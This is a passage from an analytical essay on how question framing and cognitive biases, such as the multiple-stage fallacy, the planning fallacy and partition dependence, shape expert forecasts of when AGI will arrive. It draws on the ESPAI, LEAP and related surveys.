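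This is some evidence that a brief story doesn't easily move experts, but it is little help in judging whether a story changes the dates they forecast. Someone who disagrees that AGI is too far away to worry about could bring her median forward by ten years and still disagree just as strongly. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect. Less than five minutes of reading is also a weak test of the effect of a story that people may spend hours on and then discuss with colleagues.

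A better experiment would randomly assign AI researchers to read a scenario of fast progress towards AGI, an equally detailed scenario of slow progress, or only the evidence behind one of them, and then ask each researcher for a probability distribution over AGI arrival dates. If each scenario moved forecasts towards the outcome it describes more than its evidence alone did, that would show that the narrative had an effect. A change among those who read only the evidence would suggest that they had learned something relevant.

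### Ten steps to AGI by 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, took the opposite approach. They named ten things that had to happen for transformative AGI to arrive by 2043 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened. They wrote the paper for an essay contest whose judges gave AGI by 2043 a probability of roughly 10% to 45%. The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at about human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean systems already in use on a large scale, including robots for physical work, and called it transformative AGI.

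| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for work equal to one person's | 16% | 3.8% |
| People invent cheap, capable robots and build them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
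| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

The ten estimates multiply to 0.4%, although none looks extreme and seven are 60% or more. The first five steps, which don't include the risk of war, a ban or a depression, already reduce the probability to 1.1%. The geometric mean of the ten estimates is 58%, and it would have to be 79% for the product to reach 10%.

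Allyn-Feuer and Sanders write that they were surprised by how far the result fell below their intuition. Support theory would predict a lower estimate, because they considered each way AGI could fail to arrive by 2043 separately but didn't do the same for the ways it could succeed. The result may therefore correct for obstacles they had previously neglected, or they may now be neglecting ways around those obstacles.

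### Making any event look improbable

Yudkowsky warned against detailed stories, but also against overusing that lesson. Anyone can make an event look very unlikely, even one that has already happened, by describing a single path to it as a long series of steps. He called this the "unpacking fallacy", now better known as the multiple-stage fallacy.

Project Cyclops, a NASA study from the early 1970s on searching for other civilisations, had raised the same objection. Its report describes explaining technological life on Earth as a series of steps, each with a probability below one. The more closely someone studies the process, the more steps they find, and the probability of the whole series approaches zero. This does not show that such life is almost impossible elsewhere, because other series of steps could lead to much the same result. The report compares this reasoning to an old proof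 that nobody should exist. A particular person's birth required particular ancestors to meet, and a combination of chromosomes with a probability of about one in 70 trillion (1 in 2⁴⁶). If events had gone otherwise, different people would have been born and life would have been much the same.

The arithmetic shows how much depends on the assumptions. Ten steps with an 80% chance each have a joint probability of

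0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

or about 11%. This assumes that 80% is still the right figure for each step once all the earlier ones have succeeded. Success at one step often makes the next more likely, because the same money, talent or favourable conditions help with both. If the first step has an 80% chance and each later one has a 95% chance given the earlier successes, the total is 0.8 × 0.95⁹, or about 50%.

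Other routes also raise the total. Suppose there are three routes to AGI, each with ten steps at 80%.

| How the three routes are related | Probability that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| They always succeed or fail together | 11% |
| They share five steps and are otherwise independent | 23% |
| They are fully independent | 29% |

The last figure is 1 − (1 − 0.107)³. The middle row may be closest to AGI, because different methods would probably all need plenty of chips and electricity, and a war could delay them all. The estimate of a forecaster who lists only one route would then be too low by more than half. The error would be smaller if the extra routes were much less likely than the first.

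Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated both objections. They acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low answer, and they ask whether their method is fair. They say they kept the steps general enough to cover many kinds of algorithm, and made only one strong assumption about the route, that AGI would run on conventional transistors from expensive factories. They also say their probabilities take the earlier steps into account. For example, they assumed that a world close to AGI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than today. But they expected such a world to face more regulation, a higher risk of war and more danger from engineered pandemics, which made success less likely.

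These answers address the simplest form of the objection, but not cases where an unusually good result at one step makes up for a poor one at another. A critic compared the method to adding five uncertain quantities. If each is equally likely to be above or below its average, the chance that all five are above is 1/32, or 3%, but the chance that their total is above average can be 50%. Very efficient algorithms could likewise make up for expensive chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for some of this when they combined software needs and hardware progress into the 16% for running costs. Sanders replied to the critic that the comparison was unfair because the paper's probabilities were conditional.

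Sanders and the critic also disagreed about whether AI needs a new way to learn. The critic argued that AI could run at ten times human speed and learn from thousands of copies at once, so learning time might not be a separate obstacle. Sanders agreed that copies help when computers can simulate a task well, but pointed out that self-driving cars had needed years of expensive experience on real roads. If the critic is right, the 40% estimate for that step should be much higher. Raising it to 90% would more than double the final probability, but only to 0.9%. To reach a substantially higher probability, the critic would therefore have to change several of the estimates or abandon the list of steps.

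### Listing steps and estimating time

Listing steps can also change an estimate of how long something will take. People often underestimate how long a task will take them, even when they know that similar tasks have taken longer. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy, and *Backward planning* cites evidence of it in personal, academic and work-related tasks. The original explanation is that people imagine how the present task will unfold and pay too little attention to how long comparable tasks took. Another explanation is that they remember those tasks as shorter than they were.

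Kruger and Evans (2004) suspected that people also fail to think of all the parts of a task. In one of their experiments, which Hadjichristidis and colleagues describe, people estimated how many days they would take to finish their Christmas shopping. Those who first listed everyone they planned to buy gifts for gave longer estimates. AI researchers might likewise give later dates for AGI if they first had to list the remaining obstacles.

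The analogy is uncertain, partly because the effect does not always appear. Huang (2021) had online workers break down a to-do list and found no reduction in the planning fallacy. In the experiments on formatting a dictionary entry, naming quick steps made the estimates shorter. Carney (2023) found that listing steps lengthened estimates only when the uncertainty was aleatory, meaning that it came from chance rather than a lack of knowledge. Whether a war will interrupt AI research is partly a matter of chance, but people don't yet know whether present methods can reach AGI. Other experiments suggest that listing steps has less effect on estimates for tasks in the distant future, perhaps because people think about such tasks in general terms.

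Another difference from gift shopping is that the steps to a new technology can overlap. A shopper usually buys one gift after another, so each extra person on the list adds time. Five obstacles to AGI that take three years each would add fifteen years if researchers tackled them in turn, but only three if five laboratories worked on them at once. AI that solved one obstacle might also help with the rest. Respondents who added up the times for a list of obstacles would then give dates much too late.

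Most evidence for the planning fallacy comes from people predicting their own work, whereas most AGI forecasters are predicting other people's. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts made the same mistake to a lesser degree. Those who were too optimistic were mainly leaders of AI companies, who were predicting their own companies' work, and they overestimated progress only slightly. These forecasts were about near-term progress, not AGI, but they suggest that listing obstacles could improve a company leader's forecast and make a superforecaster's worse.

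## How dividing the future into periods or scenarios shapes the answers

Every question about AGI dates divides the future into years, periods or scenarios, so partition dependence can affect the answers. When people spread probability over a set of options, their answers drift towards equal shares (50% each with two options, 25% each with four). An option such as "2076 to 2100" can gain probability just by being listed, even though it doesn't remind anyone of a forgotten cause of delay.

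### The pull towards equal shares

Someone with no reason to favour one option over another might reasonably give them all the same probability, a starting point psychologists call the ignorance prior. It depends on how many options the person has in mind, and in 2003 Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich showed that small changes in wording could alter that number. They asked some students for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the following week, which suggests two options, that it will be or that it won't. They asked others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven.

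Across three questions of this kind, 49% of answers matched an equal share among many options when the wording suggested those options, compared with 19% when the wording suggested only two. In another experiment, people chose between a guaranteed $10 and a bet that paid $50 if General Motors' share price rose more than any other in an index of 30 companies. 23% of people chose the bet when the wording suggested two options, and 11% chose it when the wording suggested thirty.

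These experiments were small, with 42 to 144 people each. Ding and Feldman repeated four of them with 603 Americans in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*. The table shows the average estimates, with the two-option wording first. The last column gives the weight on equal shares that would produce the difference between the two averages, if the two groups otherwise had the same beliefs and each wording made everyone think of the intended number of options.

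| Event | Equal share | Average estimate | Implied weight on equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 50% or 14% | 31.9% or 26.7% | 15% |
| Michigan wins a title contested by seven lacrosse teams | 50% or 14% | 27.7% or 25.1% | 8% |
| IBM's share price rises the most of 30 | 50% or 3% | 19.8% or 18.0% | 4% |
| The hottest day falls on a weekday | 50% or 71% | 56.8% or 66.9% | 47% |
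| A job applicant gets an offer | 50% or 10% | 59.9% or 47.5% | 31% |

The difference for IBM could easily be due to chance, and the one for lacrosse was statistically significant in only one of two tests. The bet no longer showed an effect (21% and 24% of people took it), though this time nobody's pay depended on the choice. In *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, an assessment based on the peer reviews, Espinosa (2025) counts the replication as a success but notes that most effects were smaller than in the original.

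The pull can also improve an estimate, as it did in the job applicant's case. People learned that the company would hire 10 of 100 applicants and then read part of a warm letter of recommendation. Both groups gave the applicant a much better chance than one in ten, but the group whose wording suggested a 10% share was off by less.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, proposed that people start by giving each category an equal probability and then adjust too little for what they know. They found this bias toward equal probabilities in estimates of continuous quantities as well as separate events, so it is relevant to estimates of AGI's arrival date. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis were still susceptible. They also revisited the fault-tree experiments and concluded that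 neither the greater availability of named causes nor confusion about categories could fully explain partition dependence.

*Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people expressed their uncertainty by giving a lower and an upper probability instead of a single figure. Their answers still depended on the partition.

If knowledge reduces the influence of the list of options, the list should affect AI researchers' forecasts least for the next few years and most for the end of the century, which is also the hardest period to picture.

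### Late dates as one option or three

A simple formula shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a forecaster puts 30% weight on equal shares, near the upper end of what the replication implies, and 70% on what she actually believes:

stated probability = 0.3 × (options that cover the outcome / all options) + 0.7 × belief

A hypothetical forecaster believes there is a 20% chance that AGI arrives after 2075 or never. When she answers a survey, she gives 30% weight to an even split across the options and 70% to her own beliefs. One survey offers four options: by 2035, 2036 to 2050, 2051 to 2075, and after 2075 or never. Only the last option covers AGI arriving after 2075 or never, so she gives it 0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 20%, or 21.5%. Another survey offers by 2075, 2076 to 2100, 2101 to 2200, and after 2200 or never. Three of these options cover the same outcome, so her answers for them add up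 to 0.3 × 75% + 0.7 × 20%, or 36.5%.

| Believed chance of a late date | Stated, as one option of four | Stated, as three options of four |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 26% |
| 20% | 21.5% | 36.5% |
| 40% | 35.5% | 50.5% |

The forecaster's answer is 15 points higher in the second survey than in the first, whatever she believes. The first survey raises the answer of anyone who puts the chance of late arrival below 25% and lowers the answer of anyone who puts it above, so it doesn't always understate late dates. Partition dependence can therefore hide an effect of imaginability. If the evidence supports 20%, but difficulty picturing late arrival has cut the forecaster's belief to 10%, she will state 14.5% in the first survey and 29.5% in the second. The survey team couldn't tell from either figure that her belief was too low.

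By the same arithmetic, a survey that split the years to 2035 into three options and grouped all later years into one would make AGI look closer.

### Adding up periods of time

ESPAI's fixed-years questions don't show respondents a list of periods, so a respondent may think of only two options, arrival by the named year and no arrival by then. Equal shares would then pull every answer towards 50%, and with the same 30% weight the formula becomes

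stated probability = 15% + 0.7 × belief

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2040 and a 70% chance by 2075, which leaves 20% for the years between. When asked about each date, she says 50% and 64%, which implies only 14% for those years. When asked directly about arrival from 2041 to 2075, she says 29%, which is too high.

Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, studied this pattern with a model that likewise combines support for an event with a prior belief in equal shares. Interior additivity means that adding a period to a description raises its stated probability by the same amount whatever the description already covers, as long as it covers something before the addition and doesn't cover everything afterwards. In the example, the years from 2041 to 2075 add 14 points both to "by 2040" and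 to "after 2075 or never", which rises from 36% to 50%. Ordinary additivity fails because the same period gets 29%, not 14%, when it stands alone. Clemen and Ulu aimed to use the regularity to reduce partition dependence.

If the pull works this way, forecasts built from "by this year" answers will be too flat, with too much probability in the earliest and latest periods and too little in the middle. That would partly offset any neglect of late dates or of AGI in the next few years.

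The length of a period can matter too. *Nonadditivity of Subjective Expectations over Different Time Intervals* reports that people's forecasts of stock price growth over ten years were closer to zero than the sum of their forecasts for two shorter periods covering the same decade. For instance, someone might expect growth of 15% over three years and 30% over the next seven, but only 35% over all ten. Forecasts of other economic variables showed the same pattern. It fits a model in which shorter periods get proportionally more weight, as if people perceived ten years as shorter than the two periods combined.

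A forecaster who thinks about AI research in this way might expect little more progress in forty years than in twenty, and so predict too late a date for AGI. This would support the rival argument's conclusion, but the cause would be a distorted sense of time rather than a failure of imagination. The comparison with stock prices is loose, however, because a price can grow by any amount, while AGI either arrives or doesn't.

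### Naming the year or naming the probability

The 2023 ESPAI results can be used to test whether people give each period an equal share of probability when they estimate when AGI will arrive. Adamczewski reports the answers before any curve-fitting. Respondents who got fixed-probabilities questions about HLMI gave median answers of 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. Those who got fixed-years questions gave median probabilities of 10%, 30% and 50% for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. The table compares the two sets of answers using straight-line interpolation between the fixed-probabilities medians. Its last column shows the probabilities expected if respondents split the future into four periods at the three named years and gave each period an equal share.

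| Years ahead | Fixed-years answers | Fixed-probabilities answers | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | about 23% | 25% |
| 20 | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| 40 | 50% | about 77% | 75% |

A tendency to give each of the four periods an equal probability doesn't explain why the fixed-years answers imply a later arrival. If the fixed-years group had the same beliefs as the fixed-probabilities group, a pull towards 25%, 50% and 75% would have barely changed its answers. Instead they are 13 to 27 points lower. A pull towards 50% on each question doesn't explain the difference either, because it would have raised the ten-year answer. If the fixed-years respondents did put 30% weight on four equal shares, removing it would lower their answers to about 4%, 21% and 39%, widening the gap.

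There is also direct evidence that many respondents were not drawn toward equal shares. Anyone who gave 30% weight to an equal four-way split would give the first ten years at least 7.5%, even for an event they thought impossible. Yet the survey's median probability of FAOL within ten years was 0%. Researchers apparently thought they knew enough about the next decade to rule it out.

The gap between the two question types is large and recurs across topics. Using fitted curves, Grace and colleagues put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away for fixed-years respondents and 17 years away for fixed-probabilities respondents. For the automation of retail sales work, the median fixed-years respondent gave a 50% chance by 2043, while about 85% of fixed-probabilities respondents said the chance would reach 50% by that year or earlier. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* describes the same tendency in 2016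 among both AI experts and workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Expertise in AI is therefore unlikely to be the cause.

The difference matters even more for late dates than for the median. The middle fixed-probabilities answer reaches 90% in 2073, leaving 10% for everything afterwards, including never. The middle fixed-years answer is still at 50% in 2063. If the chance per year then stayed the same as over the previous twenty years, about 42% would remain after 2073. Whether AI researchers seem to neglect late dates therefore depends heavily on which question they were asked.

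A compressed sense of time could explain the gap between the two groups only if it affected them differently. If forty years feel like twenty-five, a respondent will give too low a probability for forty years ahead, but will also name too distant a year for a given probability. Both groups' estimates would then be too late, with no gap between them. The fixed-years answers also don't look compressed. A 30% chance in the first twenty years, and the same chance in the next twenty if AGI has not arrived by then, gives 51%, almost the same as the median answer of 50%. Respondents could still be compressing time if they expected progress to speed up.

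A better candidate is the difference in what the two question formats imply. Asking for the year by which the probability reaches 90% implies that it will get there, so the respondent has to choose a date but doesn't have to decide whether HLMI is likely to arrive at all. A fixed-years question leaves that open, and a respondent who can't picture HLMI by 2033 can enter 0%. If so, imaginability affects fixed-years answers more, as the rival argument would also imply for early dates. The fixed-probabilities answers aren't necessarily more accurate, since the implication that HLMI will probably arrive may make them too early.

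The numbers in the questions may also act as starting points. Someone who answers "5 years" for a 10% chance may work up from there and stop too soon, making the 50% and 90% dates too early. Asking for the 90% year first would be an easy way to test this. Grace and colleagues say they don't know which type of question is more accurate, and they give the two equal weight.

### Room for "never"

If fixed-probabilities questions lead people to give late dates less probability by implying that AGI will come, an explicit "never" option might help. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, an earlier survey, let respondents choose any year from 2012 to 5000 or tick a box marked "never". The median years for 10%, 50% and 90% were still 2022, 2040 and 2075, which leaves only 10% for anything later. However, a sizeable minority could have ticked the box without it showing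 in the medians, and without a fixed-years version to compare, nobody can tell how much difference the option made.

A more recent survey, reported in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, included both types of question, though about a different event. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when there would be an AI system that has experiences, such as feeling pain or seeing. The table gives the medians.

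| Question | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Probability by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Probability by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year of a 10% chance | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year of a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year of a 90% chance | 2100 | 2075 |
| Probability of never | 10% | 25% |

Unlike ESPAI, Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the median dates from the two question types after fitting a curve to each person's answers. With about 1,400 people, they would probably have noticed a difference as large as ESPAI's, so whatever causes that gap doesn't affect every forecast about AI. The two surveys covered different events and used different fixed years. The last fixed year was 76 years away in Dreksler and colleagues' survey, compared with 40 in ESPAI's questions about HLMI.

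The distributions differ in shape. The researchers' fixed-years answers give a 25% chance by 2034, compared with 18% on a straight line between their fixed-probabilities answers. By 2100, the fixed-years answers give only 70%, compared with 90%. AI Impacts saw the same flatter shape in 2016. A pull towards 50% would produce this shape, and so would a fixed-probabilities question that discouraged people from allowing for "never".

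The public's answers point to the second explanation. Their median answers were a 90% chance by 2075 and a 25% chance of never, which a person can't consistently believe together because they add up to more than 100%. The probability of 60% by 2100 fits much better with a 25% chance of never. Respondents to the fixed-probabilities version couldn't select "never", and Dreksler and colleagues warn that this may have made its dates earlier and less reliable. Medians from different questions need not describe any one person, but a conflict this large suggests that people assign too little probability to late dates when a question gives them the probabilities and asks for the dates.

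### Three scenarios for 2030

LEAP's first survey, in 2025, included a question that divided the future into scenarios instead of years. The only options were slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It can also make a three-minute song as good as a major label's, and plan and book a family's week-long holiday. Some household robots can load a dishwasher, slowly and with occasional help. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develops cures for cancer on its own. On average, experts gave the slow scenario 28% and the rapid one 23%, which leaves 49% for moderate.

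In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected that even the slow scenario was "extremely aggressive". A respondent who expected AI to stagnate had no matching option, and might have taken the three scenarios as a guide to what was reasonable. Bouchard noted that forecasters on Metaculus, who tend to expect fast progress, did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032.

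The formula for equal shares can roughly estimate the effect of a fourth option. With 30% weight on three equal shares, an answer of 28% for slow progress reflects a belief of about 26%. If the survey had added a scenario with little or no progress, the two slowest options would together have received 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 26%, or about 33%. This five-point increase comes only from the number of options. Describing stagnation could also have made the other scenarios look faster by comparison.

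A LEAP report co-author replied that respondents had to choose the scenario that best matched reality, so "slow" included anything slower. The co-author said more scenarios would have made a demanding survey longer and the answers worse, and that other LEAP questions covered a wider range of outcomes. The co-author added that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Todd found that progress has since outpaced most forecasts, so the slow scenario looks less ambitious now than in 2025. That weakens the complaint about the scenario's content but doesn't show how the missing option affected the answers.

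A grant-maker who had recommended funding for the Forecasting Research Institute argued that the answers were reassuring, because respondents would have put much more than 28% on the slow scenario if they had thought it required dramatic progress. Bouchard replied that a very high figure could also have been taken as proof that respondents had seen past the wording, so no result could count against the question. Bouchard is right that one version of a question can't settle this. Researchers found the ESPAI gap only because they asked half the respondents a different question.

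Bouchard also cited a 2023 survey by the same institute on the risk of human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 5% when people answered in percentages, but one in 15 million when they answered as "1 in X" and saw examples of rare events. The report's author regarded this as a problem with measuring very small probabilities, separate from the general effect of wording.

A second criticism led to a correction. The report had presented the 23% as the probability that reality would most closely match the rapid scenario. But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, which is a forecast of a vote. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and that 90% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened and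 20% would if it didn't. The expected vote is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

Under the same assumptions, an expected vote of 23% would mean that the expert gave rapid progress only a 4% chance. The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP scores this question by squared error, which rewards answering with the average of 36%, while absolute error would reward answering with the more likely result of 20%.

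The LEAP team defended asking about the vote by saying that they could check the answers later, whereas people might still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress had been. They also said that the error had little effect on the report's main findings because these rested on several kinds of evidence, and titotal accepted that it didn't invalidate the rest of the report. By early December 2025 the team had changed the wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

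The new wording matches the question, but respondents may have understood the question differently. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, said he had mistaken it for a question about the chance that a scenario would win the most votes. Others may have made the same mistake or given their own probability of rapid progress, and the published averages don't show how many people read the question each way.

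## Why "all tasks" and "all occupations" get dates decades apart

Differences in how people understand a question may also explain the largest gap in the ESPAI results. Respondents asked about HLMI, which concerns every task, give much earlier dates than those asked about FAOL, which concerns every occupation. AI Impacts randomly assigned people to the two questions, and Grace and colleagues report the same pattern in three rounds of the survey.

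| Survey | 10% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of FAOL | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question, far too many for chance to produce a gap of 69 years. The FAOL dates also vary more between surveys, perhaps partly because only 97 people gave one in 2016. AI Impacts has since announced the results of its 2024 survey in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The full title includes the phrase "sooner than we thought", but the announcement gives no dates for HLMI or FAOL, so the table ends with 2023.

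### A wider target with an earlier date

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2018), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, described the two questions as "logically similar". An occupation is either one complicated task or a collection of smaller ones. Machines that beat people at every task would therefore beat them at every occupation too. The reverse doesn't quite follow, because some tasks may belong to no occupation. For any year t, then,

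P(HLMI by t) ≤ P(FAOL by t)

and HLMI should arrive at the same time as FAOL or somewhat later. The respondents' dates are the other way round.

The contradiction appears even with a single occupation. In 2023, respondents expected HLMI to arrive before either surgeons or AI researchers could be automated, although "every task" includes everything that surgeons and AI researchers do. In 2016, people who had studied in Asia gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years and of automating AI researchers within 109 years. For people who had studied in North America, the figures were 74 and 124 years. This resembles the conjunction fallacy because respondents as a group rated the whole set of tasks as more likely to be automated by a given date than one part of it, though different people judged the two.

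The contradiction doesn't come from fitting curves to the answers. Adamczewski lists the median answers from 2023 before any fitting:

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Probability within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Probability within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Probability within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

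The gap appears whether people name a year or a probability, so it is separate from the fact that fixed-years questions tend to produce later dates.

### Disruption, adoption and the meaning of "task"

Because only the HLMI question included the instruction to assume no major disruption to science, people who expected a war or another catastrophe to interrupt research would give later dates for FAOL. The average answers to the fixed-years questions show how strongly they would have to expect it. Suppose that HLMI and FAOL are the same event, that a disruption always delays it beyond the year in question, and that disruptions are equally likely whether or not AI is close. Then

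P(FAOL by t) = P(HLMI by t) × (1 − d)

where d is the chance of a disruption before t. The average probabilities within ten years were 18.3% for HLMI and 6.0% for FAOL, which makes d 67%. Within twenty years they were 34.7% and 12.3%, which makes d 65%. Respondents would have to think that a catastrophe was twice as likely as not within ten years, and that the following ten years added no risk at all. Hardly anyone can have believed this, so the instruction probably explains only a small part of the gap.

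Both questions were about feasibility, but "full automation of labor" sounds like machines have already taken the jobs, so some respondents may have estimated when that would happen instead. Grace and colleagues mention this possibility in the 2024 preprint of their paper. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi similarly wondered whether respondents expected people to bar AI from at least one job.

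The 2016 respondents expected surgeons to be automated well before AI researchers. Those who had studied in Europe put surgeons 46 years away and AI researchers 80, and the order was the same among those who had studied in Asia and North America. If barriers to adoption explained the late dates, the order should be reversed, because surgeons need licences and their patients' trust, while AI companies have every reason to automate their own research. Some respondents may still have had adoption in mind, but it doesn't explain why they expected AI researchers to outlast surgeons.

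The preprint also suggests that people may think of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. This could explain the forecasts for surgeons, but AI researchers do little physical work. The FAOL group in 2023 also had to name an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last to become automatable. Grace and colleagues sorted the answers into standard categories. The most common was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by science (77), health care (56), management (49), and arts, entertainment and media (39). Building and repair work did not reach the top five. The respondents had just answered a question about AI researchers, which may have made them think of their own profession, and people may overrate the difficulty of their own work. Even so, the answers suggest that physical work was not their main concern.

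A narrow reading of "task" fits the data better. People may think of a task as something with clear instructions and a clear result, whereas someone with a job also has to work out what needs doing. In a nearly direct comparison, the 2023 survey asked about both a machine learning research task and the job of AI researcher. The task was to take a one-sentence research question, run a study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference. Respondents expected AI to manage this before HLMI, but expected the job to become automatable only after HLMI. The difference is presumably that the job also includes work such as choosing the question and noticing when a project is failing. If the HLMI group left such work out, they were forecasting something easier than AGI, and their earlier date doesn't contradict the FAOL group's.

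Respondents may also have disagreed about what "every occupation" means. In Adamczewski's analysis, the FAOL probabilities for 2080 and 2100 form two large clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%, while the HLMI probabilities never split so sharply. Different readings of the question or different views about AI could cause this split. Many of the probabilities for those years are also extrapolations.

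### Picturing a whole job

Imaginability could produce a gap even if everyone read the questions as AI Impacts intended. The FAOL group had to think about particular people at work. They forecast dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then for the occupation they had named as one of the last to be automated, and finally for full automation. Someone who pictures a surgeon may think of sudden bleeding, or a patient whose anatomy doesn't match the scan. Someone whose list of occupations includes chief executives and presidents has to picture machines running companies and governments. "Every task" doesn't bring any particular person to mind, and the hardest tasks are easy to overlook, just as the mechanics overlooked the branches missing from a shortened fault tree.

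Support theory predicts a gap in this direction. "No FAOL by 2060" means that at least one occupation still needs people. Naming surgeons, AI researchers and another difficult job unpacks that outcome into specific cases, while the HLMI question leaves "some task still needs people" as a general description. Suppose arrival by 2060 and the general description of non-arrival each have support of 5, so arrival gets a probability of 50%. If naming the jobs raises support for non-arrival to 10, the probability of arrival falls to 5/15, or 33%, and the date at which it reaches 50% moves later.

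The four occupations alone might not have done this. Truck drivers and salespeople are weak examples of jobs that machines can't do, and weak examples can lower an estimate. But everyone in the FAOL group also had to think of a strong example, and there are signs that this shaped their answers. Among people who got fixed-probabilities questions, the average wait for a 50% chance of FAOL, excluding extreme answers, was 38 years shorter in 2023 than in 2022. The wait fell by 32 years for the last occupation, 22 for AI researchers, 12 for HLMI and only 6 for surgeons, and it hardly changed for truck drivers. People seem to have dated full automation by the hardest job they could think of, which is sensible because full automation can't come before the last job is automated.

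Unpacking explains the size of the gap less well. At twenty years, the average probabilities for HLMI and FAOL differ by 22 points. The search planners, who considered the parts of an outcome and then judged the whole again, changed their answers by only about three points. Unlike the FAOL group, they had already committed to a first answer, so their change may understate the effect. Unpacking also conflicts with Wakslak and Trope's finding that people led to think concretely gave events higher probabilities. By that finding, the exercise with particular jobs should have raised the FAOL probabilities and narrowed the gap.

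Even if imaginability causes part of the gap, we can't tell from the two dates which question it distorts. Naming jobs may have reminded the FAOL group of real obstacles that the HLMI group overlooked. In that case the HLMI date is too early, which supports the argument about neglected late dates. Or the FAOL group may have failed to picture a machine doing a surgeon's whole job and taken that failure as evidence that such a machine is far off. That would make the FAOL date too late and support the rival argument.

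A third set of questions gives some support to the earlier date. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. Grace and colleagues extrapolated each person's rate of progress and got a median of 19 years, which is close to the 24 years respondents gave for HLMI and far from the 93 they gave for FAOL. Most respondents also thought progress had sped up during their careers, so 19 years is probably too long. But an area such as speech recognition can reach human level long before machines can do everything, and respondents never had to consider the parts of a job that belong to no research area when answering these questions.

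### Checks on the examples

A researcher who worked at AI Impacts during the 2022 and 2023 surveys has proposed a check that needs no new respondents. People asked about particular tasks each saw four, drawn at random from a list of 39. Some saw only easy tasks, such as writing a simple sorting program, while others saw harder ones, such as wiring a house or solving a famous mathematical problem. If people use the examples to decide what "every task" covers, those who saw harder examples should give later dates for HLMI.

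Nobody seems to have published this comparison, although it should take little work. AI Impacts has released the anonymised answers, and *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* says anyone can analyse them with Adamczewski's code. Whoever does so should first confirm the order of the questions, because the examples can only have affected people who saw them before the HLMI question. In 2016 they apparently came afterwards, since Grace and colleagues wrote that the questions roughly followed the order of a list in their paper, which has HLMI first and the tasks near the end. If they did come afterwards, easy examples can't have caused the 75-year gap in that round.

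The check also can't reveal much about the FAOL question, since everyone who answered it saw the same four occupations. A new survey could separate the explanations with four versions:

| | No examples first | Four occupations and a "last occupation" first |
|---|---|---|
| Question about every task | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| Question about every occupation | Version 3 | Version 4 |

If thinking about particular jobs causes the gap, versions 2 and 4 should produce later dates than versions 1 and 3. If the gap comes from how people understand "task" and "occupation", versions 3 and 4 should produce later dates than versions 1 and 2. All four versions would need the same instruction about disruption. With as many respondents as in 2023, each version would get about 600 answers.

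### One estimate from both questions

Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and combines the answers. Because fewer people forecast FAOL, he resamples their answers to give both groups equal weight. He also replaces the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass exactly through each person's three points, and takes the median of the curves instead of their average. The table compares his result with that of the older method, which gives 2110 for FAOL in his calculation instead of the published 2116.

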